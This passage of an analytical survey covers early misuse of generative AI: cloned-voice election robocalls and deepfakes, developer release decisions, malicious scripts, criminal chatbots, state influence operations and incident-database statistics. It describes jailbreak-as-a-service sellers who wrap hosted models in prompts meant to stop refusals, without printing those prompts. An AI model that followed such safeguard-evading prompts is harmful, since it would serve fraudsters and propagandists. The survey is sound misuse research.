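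Kramer is hard to classify, but the best label is commercial operator, with lone hobbyist as the second class. He would clearly be a commercial operator if the campaign had paid for the fake, but Perkins Coie reports that he acted without his client's knowledge. If he did it for publicity, he had the motive of a lone hobbyist. However, his trade gave him access to a contractor and a telephone company, which a hobbyist seldom has. Carpenter is easier to classify because he made a fake voice for a fee, although he said he had not known what Kramer would do with it.

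Bateman had nearly predicted these calls. In one of his scenarios, a gang clones the voices of all fifty state governors and automatically dials large numbers of victims to demand money. He doubted that this would work, because many people would find a call from a governor or a president odd. That objection is weaker during an election campaign, when voters expect recorded messages from politicians.

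### Three developers' decisions

Microsoft did not release VALL-E. The researchers warned that someone might use it to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular speaker, but they did not say who was likely to do so. The public could still clone voices with ElevenLabs, which opened its beta less than three weeks later. Microsoft's decision withheld only the ability to clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, which mattered mostly for people who are not famous.

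OpenAI seems to have had more specific misusers in mind, people who would deceive voters or defraud banks, when it announced Voice Engine in March 2024, two months after the Biden calls. It gave the model only to a small group of partners, who had to agree not to impersonate anyone without consent. It mentioned the election year as a particular concern and urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers. A check on partners would probably have excluded Carpenter, but he had already used another company's tool.

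Microsoft then took the opposite course with VibeVoice, publishing the model's code and weights on 25 August 2025. VibeVoice can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers by dividing speech into only 7.5 frames a second, a tenth of VALL-E's rate. On 5 September, Microsoft announced that it had removed the speech-generating code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (project page, *VibeVoice*, 2025).

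That phrase is Microsoft's only public explanation. The page warns in general terms about impersonation, fraud and disinformation, but Microsoft did not say which of these it had found, who was responsible or how many cases there were. The stated intent was research, so even a harmless commercial use would have been inconsistent with it. The case therefore shows that Microsoft saw something it disliked within eleven days, but it isn't evidence about which class of actor was responsible.

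The withdrawal also came too late to recall the code. According to the notes to a community copy, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), its makers created it on 4 September, after Microsoft had taken down the original project and a day before the company explained why. The copy, which Microsoft does not control, has since gained support for fine-tuning to new voices. For a smaller model released in December 2025, Microsoft supplied a fixed set of voices "to mitigate deepfake risks" and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact its team. This restriction guards against almost every kind of misuser, unless someone works out how to add voices independently.

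### Complaints that mention AI

The best-known official figures on AI fraud come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the first to count AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center separately. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 (about 2 percent) referred to AI, with losses of $893 million out of nearly $20.9 billion (about 4 percent).

Very little of this money can be linked to cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. These scams may use fake celebrity videos or messages written by a chatbot. Calls in which someone used a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble were one of the smallest parts of the total, at just over $5 million, or about 0.6 percent.

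The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. They probably are, because victims who don't suspect AI have no reason to mention it. The 2019 theft would now count as business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. IC3 puts losses from this type of fraud at $3 billion in 2025. Unless the director had told the FBI that he suspected AI, his €220,000 would have been counted in that total but not in the AI figures.

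Families may also blame voice cloning when it wasn't used. A parent who has read about it may mistake a stranger crying on a bad line for a clone of their child's voice. Bateman noted in 2020 that reports from such families were unverified, and few people record a phone call from their own child. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses, but the figure does not show whether the voices were synthetic.

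The figures also can't show who first misused a new voice model. They don't link losses to particular models, and they leave out pranksters because a prank seldom costs the target money.

### Celebrities under a CNN logo

In September 2026 a Russia-linked operation used cloned voices in another American election, the midterms. Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks pro-Russian bots, gave 16 of the operation's videos to the news site The Insider. At least eight posts on X each carried two of them on 11 and 12 September, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). In the videos, actors such as Julia Roberts and Christopher Lloyd seemed to accuse Democrats of crimes against children and tell viewers not to vote for them.

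*Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) explains that the operators took real footage of the actors, altered the sound and added CNN's logo. *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting* (Shalev, 2026) explicitly states that they cloned the voices. It also describes later clips in which Brandy Zadrozny, a reporter who had exposed the campaign, appeared to retract her work.

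Two kinds of evidence point to a state actor. The Insider obtained links to the original posts, which it says confirm that the accounts belong to Matryoshka, a network of fake profiles and imitation news outlets that researchers had followed for some time. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that two Democratic members of the congressional intelligence committees described a classified report on Russian interference to Politico, saying that Moscow was using AI tools to undermine trust in candidates and in the elections. The public can't check the classified report, and the lawmakers belong to the party that the videos attacked. But outside researchers attributed the accounts to Matryoshka more than a month before the lawmakers made their statements.

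The audience for the Russian bots' posts on X was probably much smaller than the view counts, which the operators had inflated. Meduza, citing Bloomberg, reports that posts could gain up to 200,000 views in the first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Kramer's calls reached only thousands of people, but they were New Hampshire voters with a primary two days away.

These videos don't establish when Russian operators began cloning voices, and text-based influence operations have a longer record. The reports trace the accounts but not the voice software, so the operators could have been early adopters of a new model or late adopters of a service that 4chan users had discovered in 2023.

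## From late 2022: criminals, content farms and states take up language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on an improved version of GPT-3, on 30 November 2022, and anyone could register and use it for free. Five days later Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT because users had posted thousands of them and many were wrong. Most of those users were probably careless rather than malicious. The first documented misuse by people who clearly meant harm appeared on a criminal forum about two weeks after the ban.

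The table lists the main cases up to 2024. The dates of use show the latest that each use could have begun, since people may have started earlier without leaving a trace.

| Case | In use by | Disclosed | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious scripts made with ChatGPT | 21 December 2022 | 6 January 2023 | members of a criminal forum |
| Leak of Meta's LLaMA weights | 3 March 2023 | same day | 4chan users |
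| Content farms | April 2023 | 1 May 2023 | commercial operators |
| WormGPT, a "criminal chatbot" | July 2023 | 13 July 2023 | commercial operator |
| Accounts of five hacking groups | some time in 2023 | 14 February 2024 | state actors |
| Military chatbot based on Llama | June 2024 | 1 November 2024 | Chinese military researchers |

### Three weeks to the first scripts

On 21 December 2022 a member of a hacking forum posted a program for encrypting files and said it was the first he had written. Another member said the code looked like OpenAI's, and the author confirmed that the company's model had helped him finish it. The security firm Check Point, which reported the post on 6 January 2023, said he had limited technical skill and sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies. On 29 December another member posted a program that collected files from a victim's computer, and said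 he was using ChatGPT to recreate malware from published descriptions.

Neither post mentioned a victim. The encryption program was harmless as written, though Check Point thought somebody could turn it into ransomware with small changes. Forum members could also get better malware from one another, so the language model added little risk from those who already knew how to use malware, but a man who couldn't program had gained more from it.

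The posts are the first public artefacts, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch. As with voice cloning, fraudsters could have started earlier without anyone noticing.

### A second leak through 4chan

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted a link to download the weights on 4chan. Six months earlier, Stable Diffusion had also leaked during a release to researchers, and 4chan users had misused it within about a week.

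This time no comparable burst of misuse followed, at least in public. The early users on record were mostly hobbyists who wanted to run the model at home. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that let people run LLaMA on a laptop, and others soon fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. In June two US senators wrote to Meta that they feared spam, fraud, malware and harassment. That month the Washington Post described a sexual role-play chatbot, built on LLaMA by an anonymous creator, that would act out violent fantasies.

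As with AI Dungeon, it is doubtful whether violent fiction about an invented adult counts as misuse. But the chatbot is some evidence that sexual interest again drew people to a model its developer could not monitor. Fraudsters had less reason to use LLaMA in its first months, because the original model was not trained as a chatbot and ChatGPT wrote better emails for free. Any who did use it probably left no public trace.

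### Forty-nine websites

In April 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found 49 websites in seven languages that appeared to consist mostly of machine-written articles. It published the results on 1 May. Some of the sites put out hundreds of articles a day, and many were full of advertisements. One, which specialised in celebrity deaths, reported in April that President Biden was dead.

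NewsGuard found many of the sites by searching for phrases that chatbots use when they refuse a request, which owners had left in text they published without reading. The search would have missed any owner who deleted those phrases, so the real number of sites in April 2023 was higher than 49, and their starting dates are uncertain.

The content farms' owners ran them for profit and depended on advertisers who did not know where their adverts appeared. In June NewsGuard reported that 141 major brands had advertised on such sites. OpenAI had expected the work of checking a model's output to hold misusers back, but content farm owners could skip it because visitors who landed on a nonsensical article had already seen the adverts.

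### What the criminal chatbots were

On 13 July 2023 the security firm SlashNext reported on WormGPT, which its seller advertised as a chatbot without ethical limits. On 25 July another security firm, Netenrich, reported on FraudGPT, which had appeared on criminal channels around 22 July at $200 a month. Both products attracted a great deal of press coverage, which could easily have led readers to conclude that criminals were now training their own language models.

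A commercial operator, rather than a gang, made WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot. According to SlashNext, its maker had based it on GPT-J and claimed to have trained it further on data about malware. Yannic Kilcher had used the same open-weight model for his GPT-4chan stunt about a year earlier. The journalist Brian Krebs traced WormGPT to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer in August 2023, and the service closed within days.

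TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* (2024), by researchers at the security firm Trend Micro, revisited this trade about eight months after their first survey in August 2023. WormGPT was the only product they had found that looked like a real model trained on malicious data. Criminals seemed to have abandoned such attempts, and sellers had turned to what the researchers called "jailbreak-as-a-service". The seller provides an anonymous connection to an ordinary hosted model, usually ChatGPT, with prompts meant to stop it from refusing.

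Some sellers openly described their product this way, while others hid it. A promotional video presented BlackhatGPT as a new criminal model, but when the researchers followed an address visible in the video, they found only a web page that passed requests to OpenAI. Other sellers offered no demonstration. FraudGPT's advertisement gave the size of its training data, but TrendAI saw no evidence that the product worked and thought it might be a scam aimed at its buyers.

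The study *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from a larger sample. It examined 212 malicious services based on language models, of which 14 were sold on underground markets and 198 were chatbots set up on public hosting platforms. It identified eight underlying models. Most were hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rest were open-weight models with their safeguards removed. The study also collected 182 prompts that sellers used to get around the safeguards of hosted models. One seller earned about $28,000 in two months, a good income for one person but small for organised crime.

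The count of 212 therefore reflects how sellers packaged models more than how far criminals had advanced technically. A developer who took it to mean 212 criminal models would prepare for the wrong threat. Most of these sellers depended on a hosted model, whose developer could in principle close their accounts.

TrendAI attributed the lack of new criminal models mainly to cost. Training a model from scratch takes a lot of money and skilled people, while a criminal can get most of the benefit by tricking an existing model. It added that criminals adopt a new tool only if it earns more than the old one, and avoid unfamiliar tools because a mistake can mean prison. It expected truly disruptive attacks to remain uncommon for another 12 to 24 months. This forecast was reasonable, as Anthropic disclosed serious cases of hacking with AI agents in the second half of 2025.

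Meanwhile, criminals used ordinary chatbots for routine office work, above all translation. TrendAI considered translation one of the most disruptive uses, because it let gangs approach victims whose language they didn't speak. In early 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that romance scammers, apparently in Cambodia, were using to translate flirtatious messages between Chinese and Japanese or English. The scammers often targeted men over 40 in medical professions, whom they approached through comments about golf.

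A year later OpenAI described a more automated operation, also very likely in Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist for a dating agency greeted them and passed them to human staff, who used ChatGPT to write messages and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. The staff also had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed a "kill" value for each victim, the sum the scammers hoped to take at the end. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but this estimate relied on the scammers' own figures.

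A few of the workers in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer", although TrendAI had written that criminals were wary of using ChatGPT directly because they feared exposure.

### Did cybercrime jump when ChatGPT appeared?

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tried to measure the effect of generative AI on crime as a whole. They used an interrupted time series, a method common in public health, which fits one straight line to the data before an event and another to the data after it. Their equation is

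Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂D + β₃P + ε

where Y is the number of reports in a week, T is the number of weeks since the data begin, and ε is the error. D is 0 before ChatGPT's launch and 1 afterwards, and P is the number of weeks since the launch. The coefficient β₁ is therefore the trend before the launch, β₂ is the sudden jump at the launch, and β₃ is the change in the trend after it.

They applied this to two public collections of reports. On AbuseIPDB, system administrators report internet addresses that attack or spam their computers. On Chainabuse, people report cryptocurrency scams.

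| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022–October 2023 | January 2021–October 2023 |
| Total reported | 464,190,074 addresses | 281,115 scams |
| Weekly trend before launch | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at launch | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in weekly trend | −16,670 | +10.2 |

Both jumps are statistically significant. Malicious addresses were about 24 percent above the level their earlier trend would have reached by the end of November 2022, and crypto scams were about 76 percent above theirs.

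The main difficulty is that the method can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's launch from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, 19 days before the launch. Its collapse left a huge number of worried customers for swindlers to approach, and probably made people readier to report a scam. Straight lines fitted to weekly data can hardly distinguish the effects of two events less than three weeks apart. Luu and Samuel did control for the price of Bitcoin, but that isn't an adequate measure of panic. With that control and an allowance for the similarity between consecutive weeks, the analysis still showed a jump in scams, with a wide margin of error (58 to 1,342 a week), but the steeper trend afterwards was no longer significant.

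The pattern of change in malicious addresses also doesn't fit ChatGPT as the cause. If criminals were taking up a new tool, the effect should start small and grow as more of them learned to use it. Instead, the fitted excess over the old trend starts at 1.12 million addresses a week and shrinks to about 330,000 by the end of October 2023, when far more people were using chatbots. Luu and Samuel call the weekly decline trivial beside the jump, but over 48 weeks it removes about 70 percent of the initial excess. The decline is not quite statistically significant, so it may be chance, but there is no sign of growth.

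It is also unclear how a chatbot could have produced a million extra malicious addresses in its first weeks. Many of the addresses administrators report belong to hijacked computers, which run old attack programs automatically. A large new botnet, or a few big companies starting to send automatic reports to AbuseIPDB, could cause a sudden jump like this.

The published coefficients for the scam data imply only about 163,000 scams over the period, but the data contain 281,115. A line fitted by ordinary least squares should add up to the same total as the data, so the model may leave out a large part of the reports.

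Luu and Samuel's study shows that reports to two websites rose around the end of 2022, but it can't show that generative AI was the reason or who was using it. They advise caution about cause, and they mention that a control series can be added, though they did not use one. If reports of a crime that chatbots don't help with had stayed level in December 2022, the evidence that ChatGPT caused the rise would be stronger.

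### State hackers, and a military Llama

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Russian group, which Microsoft connects to military intelligence, had asked about satellite communications and radar. Other groups had used the models to translate technical papers, correct code and draft phishing messages. The companies found no major attack that depended on a language model, and OpenAI judged that its models gave the groups little beyond what they could do with other public tools.

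The announcement gave few dates of use. Microsoft wrote that one of the Chinese groups had been experimenting "throughout 2023", so up to 13 months may have passed before the public heard of it. If that group began in January, it started within weeks of the first posts on the criminal forum. Those posts became public in 16 days because the people who wrote them wanted an audience. Criminals therefore appear in the public record more than a year ahead of states, but the actual gap could have been a few weeks, or states could have been first.

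Microsoft was also already tracking the five groups, which made their accounts easier to find. A state unit with no known history would have been much harder to recognise among ChatGPT's users.

Chinese military researchers disclosed their use of a language model themselves. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, described a chatbot called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Reuters reported on the paper on 1 November 2024, but readers of Chinese research journals could have known about it almost five months earlier.

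Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no account to close. It called the role of a single outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in its own AI. Meta may well have been right, since the paper did not establish that anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and it was trained on only 100,000 dialogues. It is also debatable whether the work was misuse. A chatbot that answers questions for an army may harm others, but several armies were developing such systems, and within days Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies.

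A less famous case is closer to ordinary misuse. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that users who were probably in China had asked ChatGPT to correct the code of a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. The code mostly named a small version of Llama 3.1 as the model for the analysis. OpenAI could not confirm the claims, which resembled a sales pitch, or tell whether anyone had run the tool. There is probably a public record of the tool only because the programmer debugged it on a hosted model.

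### Propaganda in OpenAI's reports

With GPT-2, OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. It published its first detailed report on them in May 2024, five years after GPT-2. The report described two operations from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one run by STOIC, a political marketing firm in Israel. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, including some involved in scams and hacking, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The networks mostly added AI to their existing methods. An earlier report with the same title, from June 2025, included comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines.

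OpenAI rates the reach of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay on one platform, to 6. An operation reaches 4 when mainstream media carry its material. None of the operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report rated higher than 2. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale, co-wrote the company's February 2025 report, so these are OpenAI's own assessments, not independent ones.

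| Report | Operation | Who ran it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | anti-US articles in Latin America | likely Chinese; bylines sometimes named a company | 4 |
| February 2025 | posts for two Iranian networks | operators linked to both | low 2 |
| February 2025 | Ghana's presidential election | linked to a commercial firm | 2 |
| February 2026 | defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Russian speakers and a for-hire actor in Pakistan | low 4 |
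| February 2026 | pro-Russian articles in Africa | likely Russian | low 4 |
| February 2026 | "Rybar" content farm | Russian media network | high 3 |
| February 2026 | harassment of China's critics | person linked to Chinese law enforcement | little engagement found |
| June 2026 | posts against US data centres | private Chinese company | 1 |
| June 2026 | posts against US tariffs and technology policy | likely Chinese, institution unknown | 1 |
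| August 2026 | fake think tank | Russian accounts | low 3 |

Most of the higher ratings went to operations that got articles into real news outlets. The Chinese articles of 2024 appeared in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador, often on the day ChatGPT produced them, and at least one was labelled as sponsored. The operator had also asked ChatGPT to translate what looked like receipts from a Latin American news organisation. In Africa, news sites published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. A rating of 4 means only that such articles were published, because OpenAI usually can't tell how many people read or believed them.

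A batch of posts from the Rybar network is the best evidence that the model itself had little effect on reach. One ChatGPT prompt produced seven short posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Since the texts came from the same prompt, the difference was almost certainly due to each account's existing audience.

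Some operators also faked their audience. The firm behind the Ghana campaign had ChatGPT write 30 approving comments at a time, and one account would post all 30 under a single message. The campaign's Instagram page had about 900,000 followers, but OpenAI noticed that 54 percent of them also followed the same page about Australian legislation. Real Ghanaian voters are unlikely to share that interest in such numbers, so the follower count greatly overstated the campaign's reach.

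The Chinese case of February 2026 gives the fullest view of a state operation and shows how much of one a developer can miss. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

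OpenAI found memes and hashtags that matched the user's description, but hardly anyone had looked at them. No YouTube video from the campaign had more than four views. The user may have exaggerated the scale of the work, since these were progress reports and officials like to show progress. Even so, the refusal had stopped only ChatGPT's part in the campaign, and OpenAI learned about the rest because one person preferred its model for editing.

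### How often firms worked for states

OpenAI had put state groups and people who build malicious products in separate tiers for GPT-2, but the two often overlap. Five of the ten operations in the table had a commercial side. A firm or for-hire actor took part in the Ghanaian and Argentine campaigns, a company's name appeared with some of the Latin American articles, and a private company wrote the posts about data centres. In the fifth operation, Rybar, a user asked ChatGPT to help draft offers to run covert political campaigns in Africa, with a budget of up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious.

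Only one of the five is a reasonably clear case of a firm working for a state. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concluded that the people behind the data centre posts probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, with provincial governments as its clients. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it needs such data centres, but it gave the operation the lowest possible rating for reach, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was exaggerating the threat.

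The other four are less clear. The Argentine campaign served the interests of an alleged cult leader, and OpenAI did not identify the Ghanaian firm's client. OpenAI also found no sign that the campaigns Rybar's user had proposed for Africa took place there. The Latin American articles came from accounts that also attacked a Chinese dissident in the style of a network that Meta has tied to Chinese law enforcement. A state client is therefore plausible, but the company named in the bylines may only have placed the articles. One in ten is thus a minimum for firms working for states in this sample, and two in ten is a fair guess. The sample is small, and OpenAI chose which cases to publish.

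Recent Russian operations have put more effort into false institutions than into mass-produced text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that published an index of national "sovereignty" favoring Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. They had registered the site in February 2025, 18 months before the disclosure, but it isn't known when they began to use ChatGPT.

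In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operation ran a research centre in Latin America that claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora and its relations with India. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees produced much of the centre's research themselves, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the Russian operation a 5 for reach, its highest rating so far, and that the Iranian one placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines.

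The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Operatives have reason to exaggerate in such reports, but OpenAI checked the claims and found that stories placed in established media seemed to have reached more people than posts from fake accounts.

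## 2023–2024: what counts of reported cases show about the actors

OpenAI's reports cover only its own models. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes cases involving any developer's models. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google.org and Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online threats, published it in June 2024. They collected 191 cases from media reports that appeared between January 2023 and March 2024.

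### 191 cases, 249 tactics

The researchers used a monitoring tool that searches millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and news sites, for signs of generative AI abuse. They also searched for articles by hand, pairing an AI term or a model's name with a word such as "victim" or "fake". The keywords were all English, and all ten listed models came from Western companies. None of the ten was a voice-cloning model, but this probably mattered little, because the list also included the general term "deepfake" and many of the cases involve cloned voices.

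Two of the researchers read each report separately, labelled the tactics in it, and discussed any disagreements. A case could have several tactics but only one main goal, which they inferred from the article. Some tactics exploit what a model can do, such as imitating a politician's voice, while others attack the model itself, for example by tampering with its training data.

Nearly nine in ten tactics were of the exploiting kind. Impersonation was the most common, with 55 of 249 counts, followed by mass production of content (34), fake online personas (31) and false evidence, such as pictures of events that never happened (29). Sexual images of adults made up 22 counts and sexual images of children 9.

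| Main goal | Tactic counts | Share | Share without research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaying opinion | 66 | 27% | 31% |
| Profit | 51 | 20% | 24% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18% | 21% |
| Research | 37 | 15% | – |
| Harassment | 16 | 6% | 8% |
| Other or unclear | 34 | 14% | 16% |

The paper's percentages are shares of the 249 tactic counts, though it presents them as shares of reported cases. A case with three tactics therefore counts three times as much as a case with one. In principle, anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent of the cases could have aimed to sway opinion. If those cases involved the average number of tactics, their share would match the published figure of about 27 percent, so that figure is probably not far off.

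### How much skill it took

Marchal and colleagues concluded that most misuse needed little technical expertise, despite widespread worry about sophisticated operations by states. Their main evidence is how rarely anyone attacked a model. Of the 30 counts of such attacks, 28 were research demonstrations. The other two, neither of them the work of a criminal group or a state, were FreedomGPT, a chatbot without the usual restrictions, and a tool that artists use to spoil their pictures for companies that collect them as training data.

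The conclusion is plausible, but whether someone attacked a model is a poor measure of their skill. In one case, thieves took about $25 million from an international company after an employee joined a video meeting in which every other participant was fake. The researchers class this as exploiting easily available tools, though staging such a meeting surely takes more preparation than typing a request. Jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's safeguards, counts as an attack, yet anyone can copy someone else's jailbreak. All four jailbreaks in the sample were research, but TrendAI and the *Malla* study found that sellers were offering jailbroken chatbots to criminals at the time.

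The researchers acknowledge that their sample of press reports may miss covert uses, such as disguising malicious code, because companies keep them private. Only 3 of the 249 counts had a cyberattack as their goal, but such a sample would show mostly unskilled misuse even if skilled misuse were common.

The sample also can't be used to measure marginal risk. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) notes that the sample includes no comparison with older methods such as photo editing, which anecdotal evidence suggested were still more common.

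### Actors the reports could not name

The Google researchers noted who was responsible "whenever possible", but their paper has no table of actors or count of cases where the actor was unknown, so readers have to rely on its examples. In these, private users and a few small companies ran content farms. Both campaign staff and state-backed groups spread alarming pictures of urban decay, and consultants invented favourable news stories for a Philadelphia sheriff's campaign website.

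Goals are a poor substitute for this missing information because different kinds of actors can share them. A party employee and a foreign intelligence officer can both be trying to sway opinion, and the harassment category includes both the 4chan users who cloned celebrity voices with ElevenLabs and pupils who made fake nudes of their classmates. Even where the goal does suggest an actor, the counts can mislead, because an article about one undressing service may be a single case, however many customers the service has. Half of the 22 counts of adult sexual images had profit as the goal and only 8 had harassment, but this doesn't establish that commercial operators were more common than spiteful individuals.

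A later study by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE, 2025), a scientific body based in Switzerland, did count incidents whose source was unknown. It examined media reports from all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It found 215 incidents, according to the blog post *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). The source was unknown in 46 percent of them. Candidates and parties produced 25 percent, foreign actors 20 percent and others 9 percent.

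Because the actor is unknown in so many cases, the true foreign share could be anywhere from 20 to 66 percent. Parties may also look more prominent than they were, because they often publish under their own names while foreign services hide their involvement.

The panel counted all political uses of generative AI, including harmless ones. Parties and candidates produced the largest share, 25 percent, but foreign actors, at 20 percent, might rank first if only misuse were counted. According to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, 38 percent of the incidents related to parties and candidates were beneficial. If that rate applies to the incidents they produced, removing the beneficial ones leaves them with about 15 percent of the total.

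CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, also reports that paid commercial actors took part in 6 percent of the cases, or about 13. In roughly four of these, they worked with parties, partisan groups or foreign actors. CIVICUS found no comprehensive data for 2025 because news coverage had declined. A count based on press reports can fall when editors lose interest, even if no one has stopped making fakes.

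### Collecting the fakes themselves

Researchers at Purdue University run the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a collection of political fakes, including some made without AI. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* that coders start from news about a prominent fake and follow links to other articles and posts. They began with English-language material, mostly from the United States, and left out audio-only recordings. The original design therefore excluded Steve Kramer's fake Biden calls, which were among the best-known fakes of the 2024 election.

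Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, analysed 70 fakes in the database from the 2024 US presidential race. Only 11.6 percent, or about eight, were realistic and portrayed their subject negatively. Another 78.3 percent were openly unrealistic, and more of these praised a politician than attacked one. Several used a famous squirrel to rally support for Donald Trump, which few people would call misuse. By 2025, White House staff and staff on Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York were also publishing political fakes.

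The most convincing fakes are the hardest to collect, because a fake that fools both detection software and journalists won't be added to a database of fakes. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and Walker, 2025) tested detection tools on fakes from the Purdue database and found that all the tools struggled, especially with video.

Researchers can scan social media directly instead of relying on journalists. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* describes a scan of 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Detection software classed 5.86 percent of the election images as deepfakes. Most of these were harmless or unrelated to politics, and the harmful ones drew 0.12 percent of views on X.

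The 5.86 percent figure depends heavily on the detector. If it caught 95 percent of fakes but also flagged 3 percent of genuine pictures, the true share would be only about 3.1 percent. In the scan, right-leaning accounts shared deepfakes more often than left-leaning ones, but someone who shares a fake often didn't make it.

### One editor and Kosovo

The AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI harm, from robotaxi crashes to invented legal citations. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 by theme. Scams and impersonation were the largest group with 27, followed by political influence with 25. Sexual images accounted for 12, and AI agents and cybersecurity for 11.

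Atherton, who edits these roundups, warns against reading such figures as rates. After reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier cases, which more than doubled the number of political incidents. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political incidents came from Kosovo. The other 11 are fewer than half the number of scams.

The database is also growing faster. Atherton (2026) reported 108 new incidents for the three months to January. By mid-November, the numbering on the AI Incident Database home page had reached 1828, 210 higher than at the end of the July batch. More harm, more thorough searching, or both could explain this.

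Researchers who draw on the same database can also reach different conclusions about which problems are most common. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* took 499 generative AI incidents from that database and a similar collection, and found malicious use in 198 of them, more than any other cause. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) selected 133 incidents involving AI systems in regular operation, and found mostly unreliable output and bias. Neither result is wrong, because the samples cover different incidents. The 499 exclude older kinds of AI, which are harder to use for faking a person, and the 133 probably exclude much of what people do with a model on their own computers.

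The OECD's monitor is about ten times larger, with about 18,935 incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm) listed in November 2026. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) notes that both collections rely on news reports, so the larger one is not an independent check on the smaller. Both will miss any type of misuser whom journalists overlook.

### From 96 percent to 8 percent

The effect of sampling is clearest for sexual content. It made up 96 percent of the videos in Deeptrace's 2019 count, and the Munich Security Conference has since repeated an estimate that it makes up about 90 percent of all deepfakes. It accounts for 31 of 249 tactic counts (12 percent) in the Google sample and 12 of 148 incidents (8 percent) in the AI Incident Database's batch.

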